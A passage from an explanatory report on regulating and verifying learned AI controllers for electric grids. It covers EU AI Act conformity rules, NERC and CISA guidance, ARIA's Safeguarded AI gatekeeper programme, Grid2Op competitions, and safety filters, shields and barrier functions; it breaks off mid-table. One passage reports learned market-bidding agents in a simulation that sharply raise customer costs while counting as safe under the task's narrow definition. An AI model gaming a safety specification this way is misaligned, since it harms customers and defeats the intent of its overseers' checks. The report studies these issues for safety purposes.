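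The oversight duty is difficult to meet here because the policy has to act before a person could read the alarm. An operator can only disable the policy in advance or review its decision later. Disabling it alone is not safe, because losing one line would then overload the other. The provider would need to supply the safe state, perhaps by returning control to the old rule that trips one unit.

"Appropriate" is also much vaguer than a SIL target or the N-1 criterion. The Act leaves the provider to choose and defend a figure, at least until European standards bodies finish the supporting standards.

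However, the Act is clearer about retraining than the North American rule on remedial action schemes is. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count. A provider could therefore describe its retraining method once, with the tests each new version must pass and the limits it must stay within, and then update the policy every month without a new assessment. This seems sensible if the plan is strict, but the exemption would be far too generous if the plan allowed almost any change.

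Providers must also report serious incidents, within two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a blackout counts as irreversible if power returns the next morning. Either way, providers must report deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property, but they have more time to do so.

### Why "certified" would be the wrong word

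Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a system covered by point 2 of Annex III checks all this itself, through a procedure called internal control that involves no outside body. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the requirements, compares its technical documentation with the Act, and checks that it designed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system with national authorities. The 2026 amendment rewrote the paragraph of Article 43 on AI in regulated products but did not change the paragraph that sets this procedure.

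This conformity assessment is not certification, because no authorised party decides whether the system complies. A CE mark on a grid controller would mean that the vendor has declared its own compliance, as American carmakers do. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment for this category but has not used it.

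EU grid law does not require outside review beforehand either. A European transmission operator that trained a controller for its own special protection scheme would assess the system itself twice, once under the AI Act and once under grid law, and no one else would check it first. An American utility would need its reliability coordinator's approval, even though the United States has no equivalent of the AI Act.

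### Guidance that keeps a person in charge

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations recommends that human operators keep final authority over decisions, but NERC's binding standards do not require this.

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies in seven countries issued broader, voluntary recommendations for AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work on the document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

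The agencies advise owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. Owners who choose AI should limit its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They should keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and decide beforehand how bad the AI's output must get before they switch back. Testing should move from simple simulations to real hardware outside the live system, and only then to the live system. Vendors should disclose any AI in their products and let the owner switch it off.

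Several of these recommendations cover problems that NERC's binding rules barely address. One is drift, in which a model gets worse because the plant no longer resembles its training data. Another is the loss of manual skills among staff who depend on the AI. The agencies also ask owners to compare false alarms with the number of real events, which is especially important when faults are rare. Suppose one reading in every 1,000 shows a real fault, and a tool catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. It will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and operators may learn to ignore it.

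CISA and its partners write that international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They also consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for this setting.

Their advice to keep a person in the loop suits topology control, where operators have minutes to decide, but a person cannot approve each action of a controller that responds to a fault within a second. For these fast controllers, the advice is in effect not to use AI, or at least to strictly limit what it can do.

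### The suppliers' bright line

Control-system suppliers have proposed a more permissive rule. The briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is based on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, with a working group. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and its Global Cybersecurity Alliance convened the group, which included participants from ABB, Hitachi, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other suppliers, and from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing is not an official ISA position.

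It draws a "bright line" between generative AI, such as large language models, and other machine learning. In the most critical systems and those of medium importance, generative AI may advise, but a human "command broker" must decide on each action. Generative AI may take limited actions alone only in the least critical systems. Other machine learning may act autonomously at every level, including in safety-related nuclear systems and the control centres that matter most to the grid.

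The working group's reason is that generative AI is not deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, while machine learning can be deterministic and therefore testable. This is a weak basis for such an important distinction. An engineer can remove most of the randomness from a language model by changing a setting, but that would not make its decisions easier to verify. The inverters at Blue Cut were deterministic and still responded wrongly. A neural network that always gives the same answer to the same 20 measurements can still give a terrible answer to a combination nobody tested.

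One of the briefing's fictional examples supports the same conclusion. An operator relies on a machine-learning forecast to raise the power limit of an electric-vehicle charging station. The forecast is wrong, the local power line overloads and the area loses supply. The bright line permits the kind of AI that made the forecast, and a person decided to raise the limit.

The proposal is still useful for addressing public worry about AI on the grid, much of which concerns chatbots. A rule against letting chatbots operate breakers in critical systems would be easy to understand and cost little, but it would not show that any other learned controller was safe. Most of the suppliers already sell AI products, so they have an interest in which systems the rule covers. They argue that regulators should adopt the proposal because the lack of guidance makes companies reluctant to invest.

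### New York's inventory

Regulators often do not know which AI systems utilities are running. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November and to disclose their AI policies. The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings about any utility, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The commission plans to compare the utilities' policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

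The order is binding, but it requires disclosure and does not restrict how utilities use AI. It defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. This includes demand forecasts, which the European draft leaves out of the high-risk category, and arguably even conventional automatic generation control. Utility Dive mentions uses in customer service, equipment inspection, outage prediction and the analysis of drone images to manage vegetation, none of which is autonomous control. If any New York utility does run an autonomous controller, it should appear in the inventory.

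### Duplication and gaps

Companies can reasonably complain that AI law repeats what sector rules already require. A gas company that follows IEC 61511 already has a hazard analysis and a safety specification, and the AI Act adds another risk-management process and another technical file. EU lawmakers accepted this argument for factory machinery and moved it to a sector-based approach because, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, applying both sets of rules might create overlaps.

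The amendment lets the European Commission limit duplicate requirements only for AI in certain regulated products. This does not cover energy systems, such as grid controllers, that are classified as high-risk under Annex III. Those systems can still avoid some duplication. A product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, and a provider may combine its risk management with procedures that other EU laws require.

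The opposite complaint, that sector rules miss what is particular to learned systems, seems stronger on the details. NERC's rules do not deal clearly with retraining, and they do not address whether the training data resembled the grid where the controller will run. The AI Act covers both, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk.

But the Act sets no specific requirements for voltage, frequency or N-1 security, and a provider could meet its data and logging duties with a controller that coordinates badly with nearby relays. The Act and grid reliability standards overlap most in documentation and cybersecurity. A controller whose vendor describes it as an optimiser could fall largely outside both, because the draft guidelines would exclude it from the high-risk category and NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme might not cover it either.

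## Why do AI researchers use the grid as a test case, and how much do learned controllers run today?

Despite the gaps in the rules, the grid appeals to AI researchers who want to show that a learned system is safe, because engineers agreed long ago on what counts as failure and defined it in volts, hertz and megawatts. There is no equally clear definition of a harmful answer from a chatbot.

### What makes the grid attractive

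*Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals from the British public funding body ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), lists what makes a good early test for AI with safety guarantees. Scientists should already understand the problem, so that the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts. The problem should come in small and large versions and have an existing method to compare against. People should need to trust the result, billions of pounds should be at stake, and small errors in the starting measurements should not make the prediction unreliable.

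The grid does well on most of these. Its physics is in textbooks, and researchers share standard test networks of many sizes. Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, according to *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). The weak point is prediction, which works in normal operation but much less well during a cascade. When investigators modeled the 2003 blackout, their model stopped matching events after about five minutes.

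Designers can also let a controller fail as often as they like in a simulated grid. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) sped up training by running the simulation and the learning algorithm together on one graphics processor. Training controllers for 12 batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads took 79 seconds, compared with about 17 hours using a conventional simulator.

Another task from Pan and colleagues shows why a good average result is not enough to certify a controller. A controller decides which of 54 generators to run over a simulated day on a test network with 118 nodes. A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits costs £2.89 million a day, and keeping every generator on costs £4.34 million. They trained one controller only to cut costs, and a second with penalties, adjusted during training, for breaking limits.

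| | Trained on cost alone | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
| Evaluations with too little reserve | 7% | 0% |
| Evaluations with an overloaded line | 36% | 6% |
| The same, with line ratings cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| The same, with 15% more demand | 41% | 9% |

The first controller costs 45% less than the simple rule, but no operator could use it. The second costs 21% more than the simple rule and still overloads lines.

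Pan and colleagues warn that success on their benchmark does not guarantee safe operation of a real grid. One reason is that their transmission tasks use DC power flow, a simplified calculation for alternating-current grids that leaves out reactive power and treats voltage as fixed. A cascade of high-voltage trips like the one in Spain cannot happen in such a simulation, so a controller trained there cannot learn to prevent one.

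### Dalrymple's case against relying on tests

In a June 2025 article, David Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, argued that "probably safe" is not good enough for a grid. He criticised the usual ways of checking AI, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour, running set tests and monitoring the system in use.

He first objects that tests cover only a tiny fraction of what can happen. A controller might pass every test of equipment failure in various kinds of weather, then fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. This is hard to dispute, since the learned policy with 20 measurements in the earlier example had 10²⁰ combinations of inputs, too many for any laboratory to test.

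He also complains that engineers respond to a failed test with a patch, which can cause a new failure. If a controller wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, they might forbid shutdowns above a certain demand, and so block a necessary emergency shutdown later. This is a real danger, but proof does not remove it, because engineers also have to patch a mathematical specification when they discover they left something out, and the new requirement may conflict with an old one.

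The third complaint, that testing cannot give quantitative guarantees, goes too far. If a controller passes N independent random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3 ÷ N.

Three million failure-free tests would therefore support a claim of less than one failure in a million. Pan and colleagues report a speed of about 54,000 half-hour steps a second for their generator task. At that speed, simulating three million days would take about 45 minutes.

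However, that figure holds only if the tests resemble the conditions the controller will face in service. Nobody can draw a random sample of future cyberattacks, or of failures that have never happened. A proof can cover every case within stated bounds, including rare cases and those an attacker chooses. But it depends as much as the 45-minute test does on whether the simulated grid matches the real one.

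### What a proof would cover

Dalrymple proposes that experts and AI systems together express safety requirements mathematically, and that an AI system then produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets those requirements. For example, suppose the town with two 100 MW lines has its own 50 MW generator and its demand never exceeds 150 MW.

1. **World model.** The town imports whatever its own generator does not supply. If one line opens, the other carries the whole import.
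2. **Specification.** After the loss of either line, the other must carry no more than 100 MW.
3. **Proof.** The proposed policy runs the generator to cover any demand above 100 MW. That is never more than 50 MW, which the generator can supply, so the import never exceeds 100 MW.
4. **Independent checker.** A separate program verifies each step of the proof before anyone switches the controller on.
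5. **Runtime monitoring.** In service, software compares the real town with the model and raises an alarm if, say, demand reaches 155 MW.

Nobody has to understand the AI system that found the proof, because a sound checker rejects any wrong proof. This would avoid much of the trouble that learned controllers have with IEC 61508, where an assessor expects to trace each requirement through the design. The assessor could concentrate on the model, the specification and the checker.

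The remaining risk is in events the proof doesn't cover. If the two lines supplying a town share a tower and a storm brings it down, most of the town loses power. The proof is still valid, because it only covered the loss of one line. Dalrymple accepts the general point and limits his guarantee to settings "consistent with the mathematical model".

One of his example requirements is that voltage must never drop below a set level. Proving this for Spain in April 2025 would have required a model that included the voltage at which each power station disconnects, but many installed settings differed from the documented ones. Experts can also be wrong about what to include, and a team that wrote its specification in June 2025 could easily have concentrated on the wrong quantity. About five weeks after the blackout, Dalrymple wrote that Spanish experts suspected fluctuating renewable supply and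 trouble with synchronisation, but the European panel later put most of the emphasis on voltage control.

A controller can cause harm without breaking any electrical limit. In another of the PowerZooJax tasks, five generating companies bid into a market. Together they make £6,900 a day if they bid at cost, and learned bidding agents raised this to £395,000. The task counts only overloaded lines as safety violations, so the agents could be proven safe by that definition and still raise what customers pay.

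Monitoring helps with a mismatch between the model and the grid only if something can take over when the monitor detects it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, describes a possible design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. For the town, the backup might be a rule that cuts off some customers. The proof would then have to show that the monitor always reacts early enough for the rule to work.

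### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and published its first thesis in early 2024. According to Nora Ammann, who now directs it, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The grid was one possible demonstration. ARIA hoped that showing this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper", a system that checks what other AI does.

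The programme had three parts, for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The applications call of August 2024 offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects lasting until March 2026. Its examples for energy included dispatching power in real time, stabilising the grid's phase, forecasting demand, and updating network models as people install rooftop solar panels. ARIA planned to follow this with a little over £8 million for two to four of the best ideas. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of the results in practice by 2028.

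SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, was one of the grid projects. Its leaders, power systems researcher Thomas Morstyn and machine learning researcher Jakob Foerster, want to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, which together could offer as much flexibility as several large power stations. A central computer could not calculate instructions for them all fast enough, so the project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each learned policy controls a device or group of devices.

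*ARIA SAGEflex*, from Morstyn's laboratory PSAL Oxford, lists three tasks for the project: writing test problems of increasing difficulty, building software to train and compare controllers, and extending that software to work with ARIA's gatekeeper. It also lists two main results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices under network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of processors in an AI data centre so that the centre can provide primary frequency response.

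The data-centre result suggests how a learned controller could fit Europe's requirement for a proportional response. The controller could choose which processors to slow down while the data centre's total response followed the required line. A tester could check that total without understanding how the controller divided it among the processors. Both results are research, and neither is a controller in service with a grid operator.

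ARIA also supported SAINTES, a grid project at the University of Exeter. The similarly named SAINT is a separate theoretical project at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents.

The programme changed course in late 2025, when ARIA cancelled a competition for an £18 million grant that would have paid one organisation to do all the machine-learning work. Bids had been due by 1 October. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway, and that the competition would probably have ended without a winner.

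Soon afterwards, ARIA cancelled the grid projects' next stage, a planned second call for cyber-physical applications (those where software controls physical equipment), according to the programme's main web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing pilots could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few. ARIA's separate list of funded projects, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, describes the machine-learning part as cancelled and the applications part as "repurposed". The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

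Ammann's May 2026 thesis still lists grid balancing among the uses that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but its applications start with cybersecurity. She sees an urgent need there, and earlier projects have already produced verified software that withstood attack. This reverses the 2024 call, which excluded projects on verified software because AI researchers already thought them possible and valuable. Another reason Ammann gives for the change is that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time.

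ARIA's explanation doesn't suggest that the grid pilots failed or that proofs about grids turned out to be impossible. The change still matters, because the cancelled call was meant to turn pilots into working products, and the programme ends in late 2027. Power companies may benefit in another way, because Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections that grids and water systems now make over the internet. A firewall would be much easier to specify than a grid controller, since it wouldn't have to account for weather, customers or ageing transformers.

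### Learning to Run a Power Network

While ARIA funded proofs, other researchers tested how well learned controllers perform. Much of their work grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE, the French transmission operator, started in 2019. Entrants submit a controller, called an agent, and the organisers run it on simulated days or weeks that it has not seen.

Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, open-source software that RTE developed. Each step of a run represents five minutes. The agent receives the flows, the demand and the state of the switches, and can open or close a line, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change the output of some generators. Grid2Op then calculates the new flows. If a line stays overloaded for several steps, it trips and the power it carried moves to other lines. The run ends early if the grid breaks up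 or customers lose supply.

Rearranging a substation costs almost nothing, but it can be done in a great many ways. In the simulator, each line, generator or group of customers connects to one of two busbars, the heavy conductors that join equipment together. Moving some of them to the second busbar splits one junction into two and changes where power flows. A substation with ten of these items has 2⁹, or 512, possible arrangements. Ten such substations together have about 10²⁷ arrangements, far too many to try one by one.

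The 2020 competitions scored agents on the cost of running the grid, which included energy lost in the lines, payments for changing generators' output, and, if the grid blacked out, a heavy charge for the remaining time. The organisers scaled the scores so that an agent that never acted got zero and the maximum was 100.

A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won the contest held in the summer of 2020. Its neural network chose a target layout for the grid, and a simpler procedure worked out the switching. The network judged the resulting layouts because many different actions can lead to the same layout. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with limiting the growth in combinations. Later that year, a team from the Chinese company Baidu won both contests with a policy that proposed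 promising actions, which the agent simulated before choosing one. The 2022 winner, from the Austrian company enliteAI, adapted AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed to play board games by looking ahead through possible moves.

These agents were only partly learned. They typically left the grid alone until a line approached its limit, and much of their success came from restricting the possible actions and trying some out in simulation first. Even so, the best agents of late 2020 let some of the test grids black out. Their task was also easier than an operator's because their simulations used the same model of the grid as the final test. An operator's model can be missing important details, such as the switches inside a substation.

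To make such agents safer, Zhang and colleagues give theirs a violation score at each step, which combines the share of nodes with voltage outside its limits and the share of overloaded lines. They then use a large language model to suggest better switching for examples where the agent did badly, and simulate the suggestions in Grid2Op before adding the corrected examples to the training data. On networks of 36 and 118 nodes, their agent kept the grid running longer and had a lower violation score than the methods they compared it with.

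The cost is useful for training, because an agent trained only on "safe" or "unsafe" signals learns slowly. But it again turns a hard limit into an average. On the 118-node network, one node at a dangerous voltage adds less than 1% to the voltage part of the cost. An operator would need a separate check that no node is ever at a dangerous voltage. Other researchers put shields around learned agents to provide this check.

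In 2021, the competition added a task in which the agent had to warn a human operator before getting into difficulty. The more recent European work has moved further towards assistants that leave control with people.

### What the AI does in control rooms

AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, is building an assistant for control rooms. AI4REALNET (2026) shows a platform called AINETUS that connects Grid2Op and several kinds of reinforcement-learning agent to an interface for operators, and includes an alarm function. The platform advises control-room staff by giving them recommendations and explanations, according to *AINETUS* by LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts the software.

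Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has a larger programme, Volta. Its central project is the Grand Optimiser, a partnership with Tapestry, part of Alphabet's research laboratory X. According to NESO's *The Volta programme*, its purpose is to improve the instructions the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. Other partners are working on a scheduling adviser and a real-time predictor.

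The Grand Optimiser is still being designed, so it does not yet advise or act. The planned results are an architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. NESO does not say whether the finished system would send instructions itself, but it describes the programme as enhancing control-room decisions, and the planned interface suggests that people will make those decisions. The system also may not be a learned controller. Much of the design concerns how several solvers will work together, and a solver is easier to check than a neural network because it calculates its answer from equations that engineers wrote.

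Volta also gives verification and validation to a separate partner, the British mathematics company Smith Institute. This resembles the independent assessment that functional-safety standards require, although NESO is doing it by choice. The arrangement's value will depend on whether the Smith Institute can get the data it needs and whether a bad finding can stop the optimiser from going into service.

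In the United States, the main public effort is the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science and engineering with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in its first year, across many fields. The grid projects mostly concern planning and support for operators:

- Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to build GridFM, an AI model that simulates how a grid would behave in different conditions. Its partners include utilities such as Con Edison.
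- Arizona State University leads work on a planning tool that will go through thousands of combinations of weather, demand and new technology to find the most important ones, as ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) explains.
- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is helping to build a model for grid operators, who can have as little as three hours to review data and make decisions about market operations. A technical lead quoted by PNNL (2026) hopes that it will support those decisions.

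All three would inform people rather than operate equipment. Officials sometimes describe a more active role. In *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation* (Harrington, 2026), Catherine Jereza, an assistant energy secretary, suggests that GridFM could help utilities make instant decisions about cutting off customers. She adds that AI can reduce the need for such cuts in a heatwave by more than 50%, but Harrington cites no study for the figure.

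GridFM could affect safety without controlling any equipment. Its developers want to simulate a billion scenarios in a day, where conventional methods can take months. That would be enough to cover six times over every combination of three failures in a network of 1,000 components. But if the model wrongly labelled one scenario in 10,000 as safe, planners would miss 100,000 dangerous ones. They could use conventional software to recheck every scenario the model flagged as dangerous, but they would have little reason to recheck the others. An assessor would therefore care much more about the dangers the model missed than about its average accuracy.

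According to their sponsors' descriptions, none of these projects lets a learned controller run a live transmission grid unattended. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators, and the companies that pool flexible devices, from adopting learned coordination, despite a lot of research. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, 2025) identifies two other obstacles, uncertainty about how the grid will behave and the difficulty of understanding what a neural network is doing.

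Ordinary utilities are using AI for more modest work, such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. That would be a serious obstacle to giving such a system control, especially of a remedial action scheme, because the scheme's owner must analyse every operation.

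## How can a learned controller be stopped from taking an unsafe action?

Engineers can train a learned controller so that it rarely chooses an unsafe action, or they can put a separate component between the controller and the grid to block unsafe actions. Only the second approach can rule out unsafe actions, and only if the component correctly predicts the grid's behavior and has a safe action to substitute.

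### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning counts safety separately from the reward, so a designer does not have to guess how many points to subtract for an overload. At each step t the controller earns a reward r and, if it breaks a limit, incurs a cost c. The training algorithm then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

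where E means the average over many runs and d is the total cost the designer will accept. Most versions also give later steps slightly less weight.

Suppose the designer allows an average of 0.1 five-minute steps a day with an overloaded line. One policy overloads a line for a single step every ten days. Another has no overloads for 99 days, then on the hundredth leaves a line overloaded for 50 minutes, long enough for it to trip and start a cascade. Both average 0.1, so both satisfy the constraint.

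*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a bound on expected cost does not guarantee the cost of every run. Its main safety theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example with a cost limit of 0.5, in which the best permitted policy takes the risky action half the time. The N-1 criterion does not allow a grid controller to accept risk in this way, though it might be sensible for a delivery robot.

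A designer can instead require the limit to hold at every time step, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This is much closer to what grid rules require, but the trained policy may still break the limit. Many algorithms enforce constraints through a penalty that grows while the policy violates them and shrinks once it complies. Pan and colleagues' generator controller, trained with adjustable penalties, still overloaded a line in 6% of evaluations.

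### Training that looks further ahead

An average cost also gives the controller little warning. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but if it can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 56 metres to stop and is certain to crash. A grid is in a similar position when every line is within its limit but no spare generator can start before the evening peak.

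*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) trains controllers on a risk score that distinguishes being safe now from being able to stay safe. In its simplest form, the score is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the policy first breaks a limit and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation 10 steps away scores 0.90, one 100 steps away scores 0.37, and a policy that never breaks a limit scores 0. The full version also accounts for how severe each violation is.

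At each update, the algorithm estimates which change to the policy's weights would raise the reward fastest and which would lower the risk fastest. If the two changes conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. Suppose a policy has only two weights, and the change (1, 0) would raise the reward fastest while (−1, 1) would lower the risk fastest. Removing the conflicting parts leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and any mixture of these raises the reward and lowers the risk if the step is small enough.

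Hao and colleagues prove that each such update improves both if the directions are exact, the objectives are smooth and the steps are small. In practice, the algorithm estimates the directions from sample runs. Some risk may also remain after training, because the theorem covers only the direction of improvement and how close the policy gets to the lowest risk available.

In an emergency-braking simulation, the controller stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, and the quantity it was meant to minimize averaged 1.05% above the best possible value. Three of the four comparison methods failed from at least one position, and the fourth was safe but exceeded that best value by 39%. On four simulated robot and vehicle tasks, the controller broke a limit in 0.30% to 4.91% of runs, while constrained policy optimization, a well-known method, did so in 4.79% to 50.17%.

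That is a large improvement, but if each run were a day on a grid, a 0.30% rate would still mean about one violation a year. The tests did not include a grid. Better training of this kind would be most useful for reducing how often a separate safety mechanism has to intervene.

### A filter between the policy and the grid

A safety filter, or shield, checks every action just before it takes effect:

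1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A model of the grid predicts what would follow, ideally including the loss of each listed component.
3. If every prediction is within limits, the filter passes the action. If not, it alters the action or replaces it with a fallback.

Suppose line A carries 65 MW and has a limit of 100 MW, and line B carries 50 MW. If B trips, half of its flow moves to A and the rest to other lines. A would then carry 65 + 25 = 90 MW, which is below its limit, so the grid is N-1 secure for this event.

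A learned policy then proposes moving 40 MW of generation to a cheaper power station, which would raise A to 80 MW and B to 60 MW. Both lines would be within their limits, and a reward that counted only actual overloads would show nothing wrong. But if B tripped, A would carry

80 + ½ × 60 = 110 MW,

so the filter rejects the proposal.

It could also look for a smaller version. If x is the fraction of the proposed shift that goes ahead, A carries 65 + 15x and B carries 50 + 10x, and after a trip A would carry 90 + 20x. That stays within 100 MW as long as x is no more than ½. The filter can therefore allow a shift of 20 MW, which captures half of the saving. (It would have to repeat the calculation for every other contingency and take the smallest result.)

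In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) built a filter of this general type for a learned controller that sends new targets to 48 generators on a simulated 140-node network. The controller learned from records of a conventional controller in the same simulator. The filter's first check takes about 2 milliseconds. It limits how fast generators may change output, checks voltages, and predicts line flows with a simple multiplication, much like the "half of its flow" calculation above.

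A second check predicts the frequency over the next second and rejects any action that would lower it to 59.4 Hz, where automatic load shedding starts, or change it faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If an action fails either check, conventional automatic generation control takes over. This is a good fallback for slow balancing because operators already rely on it. Shamseldein limits the claim about worst-case performance to simulation.

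### Barrier functions

Switching a line either happens or does not, so a filter can simulate the result and decide. The output of a battery or inverter can take any value and may change many times a second. For such equipment, engineers often build the filter around a control barrier function, which is a measure h of the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The filter enforces

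dh/dt ≥ −αh,

which means that the margin may shrink, but no faster than a fixed multiple α of what is left. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of loss. If the condition always holds, a grid that starts inside the safe region stays there. (A Lyapunov function, the other common safety certificate, serves mainly to prove that a system settles down after a disturbance.)

If the frequency on a 60 Hz grid must stay above 59.93 Hz and is now 59.96 Hz, h is 0.03 Hz. With α = 2 per second, the frequency may fall by no more than 0.06 Hz a second. If generation is 500 MW short, and each 100 MW of shortfall makes the frequency fall by 0.02 Hz a second, it would fall by 0.1 Hz a second without the batteries. The condition allows a shortfall of at most 300 MW, so the batteries must supply at least 200 MW.

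If the learned policy proposes 250 MW, the filter leaves it alone. If it proposes 120 MW, the filter solves a small optimisation for the battery output u:

minimise (u − 120)² subject to u ≥ 200.

The filter outputs 200 MW, the safe action nearest to the one proposed. Real filters have many outputs and constraints, but they solve the same type of problem, a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly. The value of α affects how early the filter intervenes. With α = 5, the frequency could fall by 0.15 Hz a second at this point without the filter intervening, but the filter would have to act more sharply later.

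In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) use this condition to keep the frequency within 0.07 Hz of 60 Hz. Their ideal filter would require the state of the whole grid and calculate every inverter's correction centrally, which they consider impractical. They derive an approximation in which each inverter uses only its own estimates of the frequency and its rate of change.

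The approximation was tested on a standard 39-node network with five conventional generators and five inverter sites. When demand rose suddenly by 525 MW, the filter kept the frequency within the permitted band at several inverters where it had left the band without the filter. The filter was applied to ordinary droop control, but in principle it could also be applied to a neural network. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests also applying such a filter to automatic generation control to prevent line overloads.

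### Two tests of topology control

Two studies from April 2026 tried different safety mechanisms for topology control in Grid2Op, the simulator behind the French operator's competitions.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates one step ahead and vetoes any action predicted to load a line above 98% of its limit. The policy could disconnect any one line or do nothing, and the shield replaced vetoed actions with doing nothing. Malik compared an ordinary "flat" policy with a hierarchical design, in which a high-level policy chooses a broad move and a lower layer checks whether it is feasible. The main test forced a line out of service on a 14-node grid, with 20 runs of up to 200 steps.

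| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped the flat policy survive. But in the second row, lines still reached 114% of their limits on average, which contradicts Malik's description of safety as something the shield enforces regardless of the policy's quality. The fallback is probably the reason, because vetoing bad switching does not remove an overload that an outage has already caused.

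The hierarchical design did much better, but its shield intervened only about once in four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. The outage test did not include a hierarchical policy without a shield, which would have shown how much the shield contributed. On a larger grid with 118 nodes, the flat policy survived all 200 steps without a shield and peaked at 88%, against 87% for the full design, so that test was too easy to show much about the shield.

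The shield also leaves a gap because it predicts loading after the proposed action, but not after the further loss of a line. It would have passed the proposal that put 80 MW on line A, because 80% loading is well under its threshold.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, were more concerned with speed. Their controller does nothing until a line's loading crosses a warning level. A neural network then predicts, for each feasible action, how heavily loaded the worst line would be one step later. The controller keeps only the actions with the lowest predictions, for example 512 out of 66,978, and a learned policy chooses among them. The predictions also shift the odds within that shortlist through a "Gibbs prior", which gives each action a weight proportional to

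exp(−predicted loading ÷ τ),

where a smaller τ favours low-risk actions more strongly.

They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with the strongest method available for each grid. On the two smaller grids, this was a "greedy" method that simulates each candidate action and picks the best. On the largest, it was LJN, a specialised controller adapted from a competition winner and restricted here to topology changes. The table gives the average reward and the decision time per step.

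| Grid | PPO | With Gibbs prior | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
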